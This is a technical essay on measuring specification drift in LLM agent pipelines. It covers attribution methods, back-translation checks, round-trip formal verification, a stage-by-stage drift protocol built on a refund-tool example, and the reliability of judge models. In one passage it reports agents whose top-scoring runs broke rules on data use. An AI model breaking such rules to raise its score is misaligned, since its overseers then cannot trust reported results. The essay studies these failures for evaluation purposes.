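Removing one thing at a time, known as *leave-one-out*, fails when something else can take its place. For `may_pay`, with the provenance x1·x2 + t, the results would be:

| Removed | What remains | Function still appears? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | t | yes |
| R2 | t | yes |
| the template | x1·x2 | yes |
| R1 and the template | 0 | no |

When the three sources are removed one at a time, each has a measured effect of zero, which would suggest that the function came from none of them. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a milder case with three agents. A reference method put their contributions at 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. If every agent had an identical copy, all the leave-one-out scores would fall to zero, because the copy could do the missing agent's work.

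A common alternative is the *Shapley value*, which averages how much each source adds over all possible orders of adding the sources. *TracLLM* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing a model's answer to passages in long documents, explains how to estimate it by adding the passages in random order. For x1·x2 + t, the template makes the function possible in four of the six orders, and R1 and R2 do so in one each, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. No source gets zero, but the values don't show how the sources combine, since two requirements would each get 1/2 whether an agent needs both or only one of them.

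To recover the structure, one can look for the smallest sets of sources that are each enough to produce the output. An extended version of BLIP can find several such sets. They correspond to the separate products in a polynomial, here {R1, R2} and {t}, but only approximately, because adding text can change a model's answer. On three sets of questions, larger extracts that contained a sufficient set of sentences still produced the original answer about 90% of the time.

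Small sufficient sets can also mislead. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5, where the 3 alone produces the right answer. R3 has a similar problem, since an agent with no requirements might write a tool that happens never to touch the ledger table. It makes more sense to compare how often the generated tools write directly to the table with and without R3. If the plan or a template repeats R3, the test must remove every copy at once.

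## Translating back and checking equivalence

Regenerating the code without R1 can show that `within_period` depends on R1, but not that the function means the same thing as R1. *Back-translation* is one way to check the meaning. A model turns the requirement into code or logic, another model turns the result back into English, and someone compares that English with the original. The method needs no reference answer, and the shop owner can make the comparison without reading any code. But unlike the reversible edits in DELEGATE-52, a translation has no single correct inverse, so translating back into English can introduce new errors.

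### R1 there and back

Suppose an agent writes the faulty condition `request_day < 30`. The table shows what may happen when one model describes the code and another writes new code from that description.

| Back-translation | Compared with R1 | New code | Compared with the old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A customer can get a refund by asking fewer than 30 days after delivery." | differs on day 30 | `request_day < 30` | same |
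| "A customer can get a refund within 30 days of delivery." | looks the same | `request_day <= 30` | differs on day 30 |
| "A customer can get a refund within 30 days of delivery." | looks the same | `request_day < 30` | same |

If the model describes the code literally, the owner can see that day 30 is missing. If it writes "within 30 days", the owner will miss the error, because that phrase is usually read as including day 30. The error is then caught only if the next model also reads "within" that way. If that model repeats the original mistake, both comparisons pass and a customer who asks on day 30 still gets nothing.

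Comparing the two pieces of code is a weak test of the first translation because it doesn't involve R1. If the code has no approval check for R2, an accurate description won't mention approval, and new code written from that description won't check for it either. The two versions will match even though R2 is missing from both. Only a comparison with the original requirement can reveal the omission.

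### What agreement proves

If the back-translation matches R1, the code is right only on the assumption that the back-translation describes the code accurately. There are three common ways for that assumption to fail:

- *Errors cancel.* The code excludes day 30 and the description puts it back.
- *The description is vague.* "Refunds have a time limit" contradicts neither R1 nor a limit of 14 days.
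- *A model repeats its own misreading.* A model that counts the day of delivery as day 1 writes `request_day <= 29`, then describes this as "up to and including day 30". The words match R1 exactly, but the deadline is a day early.

When models explain code, they can describe what it would usually do instead of what it does. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small changes to working programs and asked models to explain the altered code. In a sorting function, they changed `len(arr) > 1` to `len(arr) < 1`, and GPT-4 still described a check for lengths greater than 1. In tests on 150 altered versions of human-written programs, a reader could identify the change from GPT-4's explanations 49.3% of the time and from GPT-5.2's 85.3% of the time. Some of the other explanations were true but left out the changed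 detail.

Familiarity with the original can make a back-translator worse at exposing errors. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) trained a small translation model on a manufacturer's farm machinery manuals, then had it translate manuals with planted errors back into English. The trained model scored higher on translation quality, but its translations hid many errors that the untrained model's had shown. This happened most often when the planted error weakened "must" to "should", presumably because the model had learned to expect "must" in such sentences. A separately trained model that read both versions side by side caught most of the planted errors, though it did poorly on changed units.

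### Round trips as a test of models

Oksanen cites an example of the same problem from early research on machine translation, in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English. Round trips can still be useful for comparing models, where a few lucky matches matter less. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had models describe pieces of code in at most 128 characters and then rewrite the code from the description, and they checked the new code with unit tests. For seven models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the results correlated closely with the standard measure of coding ability (r = 0.96).

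They also checked whether the descriptions helped by replacing each one with "TODO: Implement." DeepSeekCoder-33B passed the tests 40.2% of the time with its own descriptions and 9.8% with the placeholder. PaLM 2-S passed 8.3% with its descriptions and 8.5% with the placeholder, so its descriptions did not help. The same control would suit R5, since a model may store whole cents even without being told to. However, a description that just copies the code would get a perfect score.

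### Texas statutes in logic

The most detailed test of a full round trip, *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. Each step was a separate call, so the model did not have the original rule in its input when it wrote the second formula. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then searched for a case in which the two formulas gave different answers. For `request_day < 30` and `request_day <= 30`, it would return day 30. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent.

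When the formulas differed, a model read the rule, the back-translation and both formulas, and identified the earliest step that had changed the meaning. The system repaired that step, redid the later ones and checked again, up to three times. The table gives the percentage of rules with equivalent formulas for this method and three alternatives: no repair, repairing a randomly chosen step, and starting again from the original rule.

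| Rules and translating model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Step diagnosed by the same model | Step diagnosed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation, Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | (same) |
| Transportation, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

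Targeted repair works well if the diagnosis is good. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for transportation rules and 97% for wildlife rules, which meant redoing almost everything. This was largely due to a prompt instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, the figures fell to 9% and 16%, respectively. In two reruns of the whole experiment, the small advantage of targeted repair with Opus 4.6 over starting again disappeared for the wildlife rules.

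#### Does passing the check mean the formula is right?

Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether each rule and its back-translation implied each other. They counted a rule as having drifted if the two texts seemed contradictory or unrelated. After targeted repair, rules that still failed the solver's check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. With both models and both codes combined, 31% of the failing rules and 15% of the passing rules had drifted.

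The check therefore gives some information about meaning, but less than the ratio suggests, because a poor back-translation can cause both drift and a failed check even when the first formula is correct. One of the researchers read the formulas for 25 rules without knowing which had passed. The formulas were faithful for 13 of the 14 rules that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed, and the other four each had one detail wrong. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, and most of the failures were false alarms caused by the return steps.

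The published counts also suggest that repair improved agreement more than it reduced drift in meaning. Across the four combinations in the table, with each model diagnosing its own failures, repair raised the share of rules that passed from 57% to 83%, but the share of all rules that had drifted fell only from 19.0% to 17.7%. This is partly because Opus 4.6 most often identified the final translation as the faulty step, and repairing that step changes neither the first formula nor the back-translation. The drift measure is crude, so it may have missed some improvement.

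No repair method fixed 26 of the rules. Some had exceptions, which the back-translation restated as positive rules and the next step inverted. Others had numerical limits that depended on a second condition, which often disappeared. R2 would probably be difficult for both reasons if someone wrote it as "no refunds over 500 euros unless a manager approves".

### Describing a specification without seeing the requirement

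A team can also skip the second formula and compare the two English texts. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for formal specifications that a verifier can check against code. A successful proof does not show that the specification matches the requirement. If the requirement is to sort a list but the specification only says that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification.

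The tool, also called claimcheck, makes two model calls. One model describes the formal specification in English without seeing the requirement. Another model, the judge, compares that description with the requirement without seeing the specification. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removed the last. The description mentioned the last element, and the judge detected the mismatch.

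The test data consist of 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal text. Of these, 362 use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The others are mathematical statements for three programs that check proofs: Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). Amster and colleagues created faulty pairs by, for example, negating a statement or changing a number. About a third of all the pairs contain harmless rewrites, such as an added "and true", and count as faithful, so a judge can't do well just by detecting edits.

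The scores are *macro recall*, the average of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs rejected. Guessing would score 50. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the pairs.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
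| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The fairest baseline is the call that had the same list as claimcheck's judge. Over that baseline, claimcheck gained 4.2 to 6.0 points, and over a plain call it gained 8.2 to 9.8. When the describing model could read the requirement, claimcheck caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs. An agent that has just written code from R1 has already read the requirement, so it is a poor choice to describe that code.

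Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck missed more faults than the single call with the list (11.6% against 4.1%). Of the three mathematical sets, only the Lean set has tightened and loosened inequalities, the kind of error in `request_day < 30`. A team that cares more about missed faults than false alarms might prefer the single call.

Even a checker with good scores leaves many specifications to review. On Dafny, claimcheck rejected 94.5% of faulty specifications and 8.3% of faithful ones. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 specifications were faulty, claimcheck would, at the same rates, reject about 95 of those and 75 faithful ones, so 44% of its rejections would be wrong. The 831 specifications it accepted would include only five or six faulty ones.

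Stronger judges seem to benefit less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call, and claimcheck came within about a point of Gemini's score with the list. Weaker judges gained up to 27 points over a plain call. However, these comparisons used the version in which the judge is also given the formal text. With Sonnet 4.6, that version did worse than the full version, so the full version might still help a strong judge. The data are also limited, because every specification is short and plain negations, which are easy to spot, make up 92% of the faulty Isabelle pairs and 83% of the faulty Rocq pairs.

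### A comparison that favoured the direct judge

Amster and colleagues cite an experiment that had the opposite result. *Mathesis* (2025) compared three methods of checking Lean versions of Chinese university entrance exam problems, using DeepSeek-V3 throughout and human labels as the standard.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
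| LeanScorer, which checks each condition and conclusion separately | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The practical meaning of this depends on what the scores count. *Mathesis* attributes back-translation's low recall to missed inconsistencies, which would mean that back-translation overlooked half of the faulty statements. If the scores instead count faithful statements, back-translation rejected half of those but was right about 93% of the ones it accepted. The direct judge's result would then be less impressive, because a judge that accepted everything would score the same if 73% of the statements were faithful.

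The disagreement with claimcheck may also come from the data. The faulty statements in *Mathesis* were mistakes models had actually made, whereas fixed editing rules produced most of the faults in claimcheck's data. DeepSeek-V3 is also an old model. The two experiments don't establish that either method is better in general.

Using both a direct judge and back-translation may be worthwhile, because they tend to flag different statements. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used both to check Lean translations of textbooks. In one project, the direct judge flagged 18% of statements and back-translation flagged 19%, but they agreed on only 78.4%. These figures imply that both methods flagged the same statement only about 8% of the time, so most flagged statements were caught by just one method. The two methods used different models as judges, which may explain part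 of the disagreement.

The direct judge's verdicts matched those of two experts in 18 of 20 cases. For example, it caught a case where the textbook stated a result for matrices of any size, but the agent had proved it only for sizes one to seven. Reviewing every statement that either method flagged would mean reading nearly 30% of the project.

### Checking clause by clause

A judge that compares whole texts may react to wording instead of meaning. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, found this when they first tried back-translation on Java specifications. Their tool, Monty, instead has a model identify the substantive clauses in the requirement and the back-translation. It checks that the back-translation includes every clause of the requirement and adds nothing else. The model gives a score from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (full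 match). Monty averages eight scores and discards any translation whose average is below 0.6.

One of their examples resembles R1. A program can insert an item into a Java list at any position up to and including the list's current size. One translation required the position to be less than the size, and the model detected that the case where they are equal was missing. For the refund tool, "including day 30" would be a separate clause, and "fewer than 30 days" would not match it.

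On the main set of 416 tasks, the first answer from Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, was right 312 times (75.0%). Monty returned an answer for only 344 tasks and was right on 315 of them (91.6%). It produced almost no extra correct answers, but it withheld many wrong ones, so a person could handle those tasks instead. The benefit was smaller for stronger models. On 96 tasks, Monty raised the share of returned answers that were right from 88.5% to 95.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 90.6% to 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

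The clause check alone doesn't explain Monty's results, because Monty also generates several candidates, runs tests and sometimes asks a simulated user to choose. Liu and colleagues tested the check separately by measuring the probability that it ranks a correct candidate above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. The clause check scored 0.659, a direct judge 0.622 and simple back-translation 0.610. Without the surrounding code for context, the clause check fell to 0.618. The score is too unreliable to replace a review, so splitting texts into clauses is useful mainly because it shows the owner which part to look at.

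### When an exact check is possible

Whether anyone can prove two representations equivalent depends on what kinds of text they are.

| Pair | Strongest check | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Two formulas in a logic that a solver can decide | a solver such as Z3 | equivalence, or a case where they differ |
| Two Lean statements or two Dafny contracts | a proof that each implies the other | equivalence if the proof succeeds, nothing if it merely fails |
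| Two problem files in the planning language PDDL | comparison software for that domain | equivalence, in the few domains that have such software |
| A formal specification and a program | a verifier | that the program meets the specification, which is refinement |
| Two ordinary programs | shared tests | a difference, but not equivalence in general |
| English and anything else, including more English | a judge model or a person | an opinion |

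Tests can check whether two versions of a small function are equivalent by trying every input in a range. `within_period` takes a single number, so a test can compare the two versions for every day from 0 to 365. Most programs have too many possible inputs for this, and as Allamanis and colleagues note, no method can decide equivalence for all programs.

As with PDDL and temporal logic, well-formed text can still have the wrong meaning, and models may struggle even to write well-formed text. *ITPEval* (2026) tested round-trip translation between English and several proof languages. In Lean, the formal text was well formed both before and after the round trip in only 36 of about 490 cases.

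There is no exact check for the step from English to a formal text. *ProofBridge* (2025) calls directly measuring how well the two align an unsolved challenge, but treats equivalence between two Lean theorems as tractable. The owner's judgment is therefore most valuable for checking the first formal version. Once the owner has confirmed that `request_day <= 30` is right, a solver can compare every later version of the condition with it, and nobody needs to translate the condition back into English again.

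An agent can get that confirmation by asking about a case where two candidate versions give different results, as Monty does when it asks a user to choose. For R1, the agent could ask, "A parcel arrived on 1 March. Should a customer who asks for a refund on 31 March get one?"

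## A measure of specification drift, stage by stage

A question about 31 March can confirm one requirement at one stage. Finding where a whole pipeline loses meaning requires checking every requirement at every stage and scoring the results so that the stages can be compared. No established standard exists for this. According to *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026), existing approaches each cover a different part of the problem, such as the final task score, the trace of calls, or violations of rules declared in advance. The protocol below combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

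### The protocol

1. *Fix the requirements.* List each one with an identifier, a status (active, proposed or withdrawn), a severity and at least one test. The owner confirms the list.
2. *Freeze the artifacts.* After each stage, save exactly what the next stage receives.
3. *Score every active requirement in every artifact.* Is it present? Is its content correct? Does it still have binding force?
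4. *List what shouldn't be there.* This means additions that nobody requested and withdrawn requirements that an artifact still treats as active.
5. *Test behaviour separately*, with tests written from the confirmed list and not from the plan.

The first step should include a check that each requirement was available to the first stage. If the owner told an accountant about the 500-euro limit but never typed it in the chat, no stage could have lost it. Yan and colleagues ran this check before scoring any agent and found that 358 of their 371 components were both settled and recoverable from the conversation.

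Freezing can also preserve a mistake. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the files given to a judge model lacked the agent's tool calls. The files' hashes, short fingerprints used to detect changes, all matched because the calls were already missing when the hashes were computed. Restoring the calls shrank one of the judge's measured contrasts from 13 to 2. Opening a few of the files is a useful way to check what the judge will receive.

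In step 3, the second question covers limits, conditions and what names refer to. R3 fails that question if "the ledger table" now refers to an old archive. The third question applies to code as well as prose, since an approval check that the payment code never calls is not binding. A requirement is *intact* if all three answers are yes.

### The formulas

Let n be the number of active requirements and k the stage. The other terms are counts.

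- retentionₖ = presentₖ / n
- weakeningₖ = non-bindingₖ / presentₖ
- additionsₖ = unrequestedₖ / statementsₖ
- lossₖ = lostₖ / intactₖ₋₁

"Non-binding" counts requirements that are present but no longer restrict anyone. "Statements" counts every demand in the artifact, whether or not the owner asked for it. "Lost" counts requirements that were intact before the stage but not after it, including any that the stage weakened or distorted without removing their words. Dividing by the number intact before the stage excludes requirements that earlier stages had already lost.

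A requirement can also come back, so the number intact changes by

intactₖ = intactₖ₋₁ − lostₖ + restoredₖ.

### R1 to R6 through four stages

Suppose compaction turns a long chat about the refund tool into a summary. A planning agent works from the summary, an orchestrator writes a brief from the plan, and a coding agent works from the brief. The last column gives the results of the behaviour tests.

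| | Summary | Plan | Brief | Code | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | intact | intact | intact | wrong: `request_day < 30` | refuses a request made on day 30 |
| R2 | intact | intact | weakened: "flag for a manager to review" | weakened: flags the refund, then pays | pays 800 euros without approval |
| R3 | intact | intact | intact | intact | met |
| R4 | intact | wrong: "processed" | wrong: "processed" | wrong: `paid` | emails before settlement |
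| R5 | intact | missing | missing | restored: `amount_cents` | met |
| R6 | missing | missing | missing | missing | deletes a record without asking |

The owner had withdrawn three items: the gift card rule, the 14-day period and the 200-euro limit. The summary also lists the gift card rule as active, and the plan repeats this error. The plan adds a discount code to the settlement email, and this addition remains in the code.

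| | Summary | Plan | Brief | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 5/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| Weakening | 0/5 | 0/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Present but with wrong content | 0/5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Additions | 0/6 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Withdrawn items still active | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Number intact | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss at this stage | 1/6 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Number restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

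The code contains something for five of the six requirements, but only two of them are intact, so retention alone makes the code look better than it is. The loss figures are worst for the plan and the code, but the code's 1/2 is only one requirement out of two. With so few requirements, one should add up the counts from many specifications before dividing.

#### Why restored requirements need their own row

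The coding stage broke R1, and it restored R5 only because the coding model stores whole cents by default. Comparing totals would hide the damage to R1, because the brief and the code each have two intact requirements.

Counting restorations separately also shows how much came through without interruption. Multiplying the shares that survived each stage gives

5/6 × 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/6,

which is R3 alone. (The multiplication works here because nothing came back before the last stage.) It helps to note where a restored requirement came from. If the agent reread the original specification or asked the owner, the pipeline has a working repair mechanism, but a lucky default says nothing about the next specification.

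A pipeline can detect a loss without repairing it. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) sorted 240 sequences by outcome, all from a pipeline whose evidence the researchers had deliberately damaged. In 71 of them, the pipeline detected the damage but didn't recover. Only 17 counted as preserved successes, and most of the rest failed because a stage's output didn't pass a structural check. A final success rate would not distinguish among the 223 failures.

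### Equal totals, different faults

Here are three more pipelines for the same six requirements, with the number intact after each stage.

| Pipeline | Summary | Plan | Brief | Code | Behaviour tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

In pipeline A, the summary omits R3 and R6. In pipeline B, the brief omits R1 and R2. Both finish with a retention of 4/6, so they would look equally good in a report that gave only that number. But A needs a list of lasting instructions that bypasses the summary, whereas B needs a better format for its briefs. The consequences also differ, because B pays large refunds without approval.

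Pipeline C passes every test, although its plan omits R5 and its brief reduces R2 to "approval is outstanding". The coding model stores whole cents by default and has a standing instruction to check authorisation before it writes any payment code, so the code still meets both requirements. But the agent that writes the tests gets the same brief without that instruction and writes no test for approval. Someone who later simplifies the payment code could remove the check, and every test would still pass. Sun and colleagues scored the handoff and the action separately for this reason.

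Tests that check only the result can also miss a broken side constraint. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rescored agents on customer-service tasks and counted a success only if the agent had also followed the procedure. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58 and Mistral's from 0.68 to 0.16. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, where agents improved a model that predicts flight delays, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Step 5 therefore has to examine the agent's log as well as the finished tool.

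### A profile before a score

A team will eventually want a single number, but it should look at a breakdown by requirement type first. In the worked example, two of the six requirements are intact in the code. Both are among the three side constraints, and none of the three requirements that describe what customers and managers get (R1, R2 and R4) is intact. A reviewer who saw only "33%" would not know that the code had failed to preserve every requirement of that second type.

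Retention also differs by type in real measurements. Wang and colleagues found that, with every method they tried, summaries kept process constraints, such as searching the web before answering, least often. Preferences, such as metric units, tended to survive best with the language models. An average over the five types would therefore depend on how many of each the researchers happened to write.

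Severity has to come from a written rule, preferably the owner's. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of models grade how serious it would be to leave particular facts out of a medical note. Without a rubric, two frontier models reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Because the models also changed, the rubric may not explain the whole increase.

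The same experiments give a strong reason not to average. One of the judges checked about 38 facts per note. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The gap was small because one missing fact barely changes an average over 38, and no threshold separated the two groups well. When Fox and colleagues flagged a note if any critical fact was missing, they caught 2.7 times as many faulty notes from the same verdicts, with the same rate of false alarms. They found this rule after seeing the verdicts, but it held up on a larger set that included new notes.

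For the refund tool, the equivalent rule is that a run fails if R2, R3 or R6 is missing, wrong or weakened in any artifact. Anyone who still needs a single score can use the share intact, with the profile next to it.

### How much identical runs differ

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that "one run is one draw." If retention falls from 5/6 to 4/6 after a team changes the planning prompt, the new prompt may not be the cause. The team first needs a *noise floor*, which is how much the measure varies when nothing changes.

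In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on a standard benchmark and found that an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Results can vary even more within a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 52 identical runs of one agent-model pairing typically varied more than the averages of six different pairings did. When two pairings were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and ranking them reliably would have taken about 39 to 113 runs of each.

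Newer models differ in how much their scores vary between repeated runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications that keep changing, the standard deviation of the grade across three full repeats was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. A noise floor measured on one model therefore can't be reused for another.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a method that needs few runs. The researchers ran each baseline three times, took the standard deviation as the noise floor, and judged single runs of a changed agent against it. This assumes that the change doesn't affect the noise. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could be from half to six times the measured one. With ten runs, the range narrows to 0.7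 to 1.8 times.

#### Noise from the scoring

Part of the variation comes from the scorer, which can be measured by scoring the same unchanged artifacts twice. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up programs, did this with 173 finished submissions. Rescoring accounted for about a third of the variance between independent runs, although that estimate is very imprecise. Ten submissions changed between correct and incorrect even though their code stayed the same. In *AgentLens*, by contrast, 60.5% of the variance came from whether the agent reached a verified final state.

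Steady scores can mislead as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a tool whose scores hardly varied between repeats because its scoring gave quite different runs the same result. Very low variation in a drift measure may also mean that the judge gives every plan the top score.

### Fair comparisons between pipelines

Both pipelines should process the same specifications so that their results can be compared requirement by requirement. Suppose they each process ten specifications with six requirements each. Pipeline A loses nine requirements that B keeps, and B loses three that A keeps. The requirements that both keep or both lose don't help distinguish the pipelines. For the other twelve, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to three about 15% of the time, so the evidence against A is weak. Wu and colleagues paired their runs in a similar way to compare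 different conversations.

Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the requirements as independent. If a summary leaves out a whole paragraph, all the requirements in it disappear together. A standard correction divides the number of requirements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per specification and ρ is the correlation between whether one requirement survives and whether others in the same specification do. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.5, the 60 requirements carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by treating their five tasks, rather than their 1,470 planned runs, as the sample. They estimated how often an agent fails some version of a request it had handled directly, averaged over the tasks, and the resulting interval was wide, from 25.6% to 45.1%. Adding specifications improves such an estimate more than adding runs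 of the same one.

#### A control with the original specification

Some errors look like drift but happen because the task is difficult. A control run helps separate the two by giving the coding agent the confirmed list of requirements word for word, along with its usual task. If the control also writes `request_day < 30` in four runs out of ten, the brief didn't cause that share of the errors. The loss happened between the confirmed list and the coding agent if the control always gets R2 right and the pipeline rarely does. The effect of the rewriting is the control's score minus the pipeline's. Effective retention, the measure used for compaction, includes a similar comparison in its formula.

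The control should differ from the pipeline in no other way. Yan and colleagues' control also had clearer information, so here both the control and the pipeline should start from requirements the owner has confirmed.

### Testing the detector with seeded errors

A drift measure depends on how reliably its detector finds drift. One can test the detector by deliberately inserting an error into a clean artifact and checking whether the detector finds it. For the refund tool, one could make six faulty copies of a clean brief, one for each kind of failure, for example by deleting R5, changing R2's "must" to "should" or pointing R3 at the wrong table. The test set also needs unchanged copies and harmless rewordings, such as "50,000 cents" for "500 euros".

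Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, seeded errors into class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a system and how they relate. They made 547 faulty diagrams and asked three models to compare each one with a description of the system. The models detected 82.4% of the errors overall, but they caught 97.8% of attributes from an unrelated field and only 62.3% of missing attributes. Removed classes and relationships were in between, at about 73%. A high overall rate can therefore result from seeding mostly easy errors.

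Testing a judge on unaltered diagrams matters as much as testing it on faulty ones, because a judge that reports problems everywhere will catch most of the seeded errors. GPT-5-mini detected 86.6% of the seeded errors and GPT-5.3-Codex detected 87.1%. But on unaltered diagrams, people considered only 35.5% of the problems reported by GPT-5-mini valid, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

With both rates in hand, one can correct the measured loss. Let s be the share of real losses the detector reports and f the share of intact requirements it wrongly reports as lost. If it reports a share o as lost, the true share is about

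(o − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the judge catches 60% of deliberately seeded losses (s), wrongly marks 5% of intact requirements as missing (f), and marks 16% of requirements as missing in a real run. The corrected estimate of the share that is missing is (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 20%. This correction assumes that real losses are about as hard to spot as the seeded ones, and it becomes useless as s approaches f.

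#### Checking the seeds and the tests

Seeded errors can be faulty themselves. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. The failed notes often still contained the fact somewhere else. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that one judge's accuracy on Turkish appeared to fall by 32 points because an output length limit had cut off some of the generated test items. The false drop persisted in a sample ten times larger and in a further controlled experiment, and the researchers discovered the problem only when someone read the items.

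Behaviour tests need the same treatment. For each requirement, Wu and colleagues made a faulty program that removed or reversed only that requirement, and they required the matching test to fail. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports tests that caught fifteen of sixteen deliberately broken programs. The sixteenth reordered the caller's own list, and the tests missed it because the list they used was already in order. A test for R1 that tries only days 12 and 45 has the same flaw.

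The researchers also traced every test to a sentence in the specification, to find tests for behavior that nobody had asked for. Two suspect tests remained after this check, and excluding one of them lowered a measured correctness rate from 0.667 to 0.500.

### How reliable are judge models?

Programs can run the behaviour tests, but a judge model or a person has to answer most of the questions in step 3. Judge models are weakest at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes that differed in one fact, and gave judges the transcript of the consultation. Eight versions of a judge scored the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would score 50%. This is probably because an omission leaves no wrong statement in the note for the judge to identify.

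In practice there is no clean twin to compare with. The table shows how often several methods flagged a single note.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, average of eight calls | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| One yes-or-no verdict, eight calls combined | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, check each one, flag if a critical fact is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
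| One call with a long reasoning budget that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking a judge "Is anything missing?" hardly works. Listing the facts first and checking them one at a time works better, though even the best method missed most of the omissions. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list but still asked for one overall score, this produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact.

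This favours the protocol, in which judges check one requirement at a time from a list the owner has already confirmed. Judges may therefore do better on specifications than on medical notes. Some direct evidence supports this. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether a summary still stated one constraint, its verdicts matched those of Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5% of 1,985 cases. Judges that rated whole documents did much worse in the tests by Laban and colleagues.

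In the medical experiments, every practical method missed most omissions when a second mention of the fact remained elsewhere in the note. The best method flagged only 7% of these cases. The equivalent would be a brief that drops R2 but mentions "once the manager has approved" in a paragraph about emails. The judge should have to quote the sentence that makes approval a condition of payment, so that a person can see when it has quoted the wrong one.

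#### False alarms and long logs

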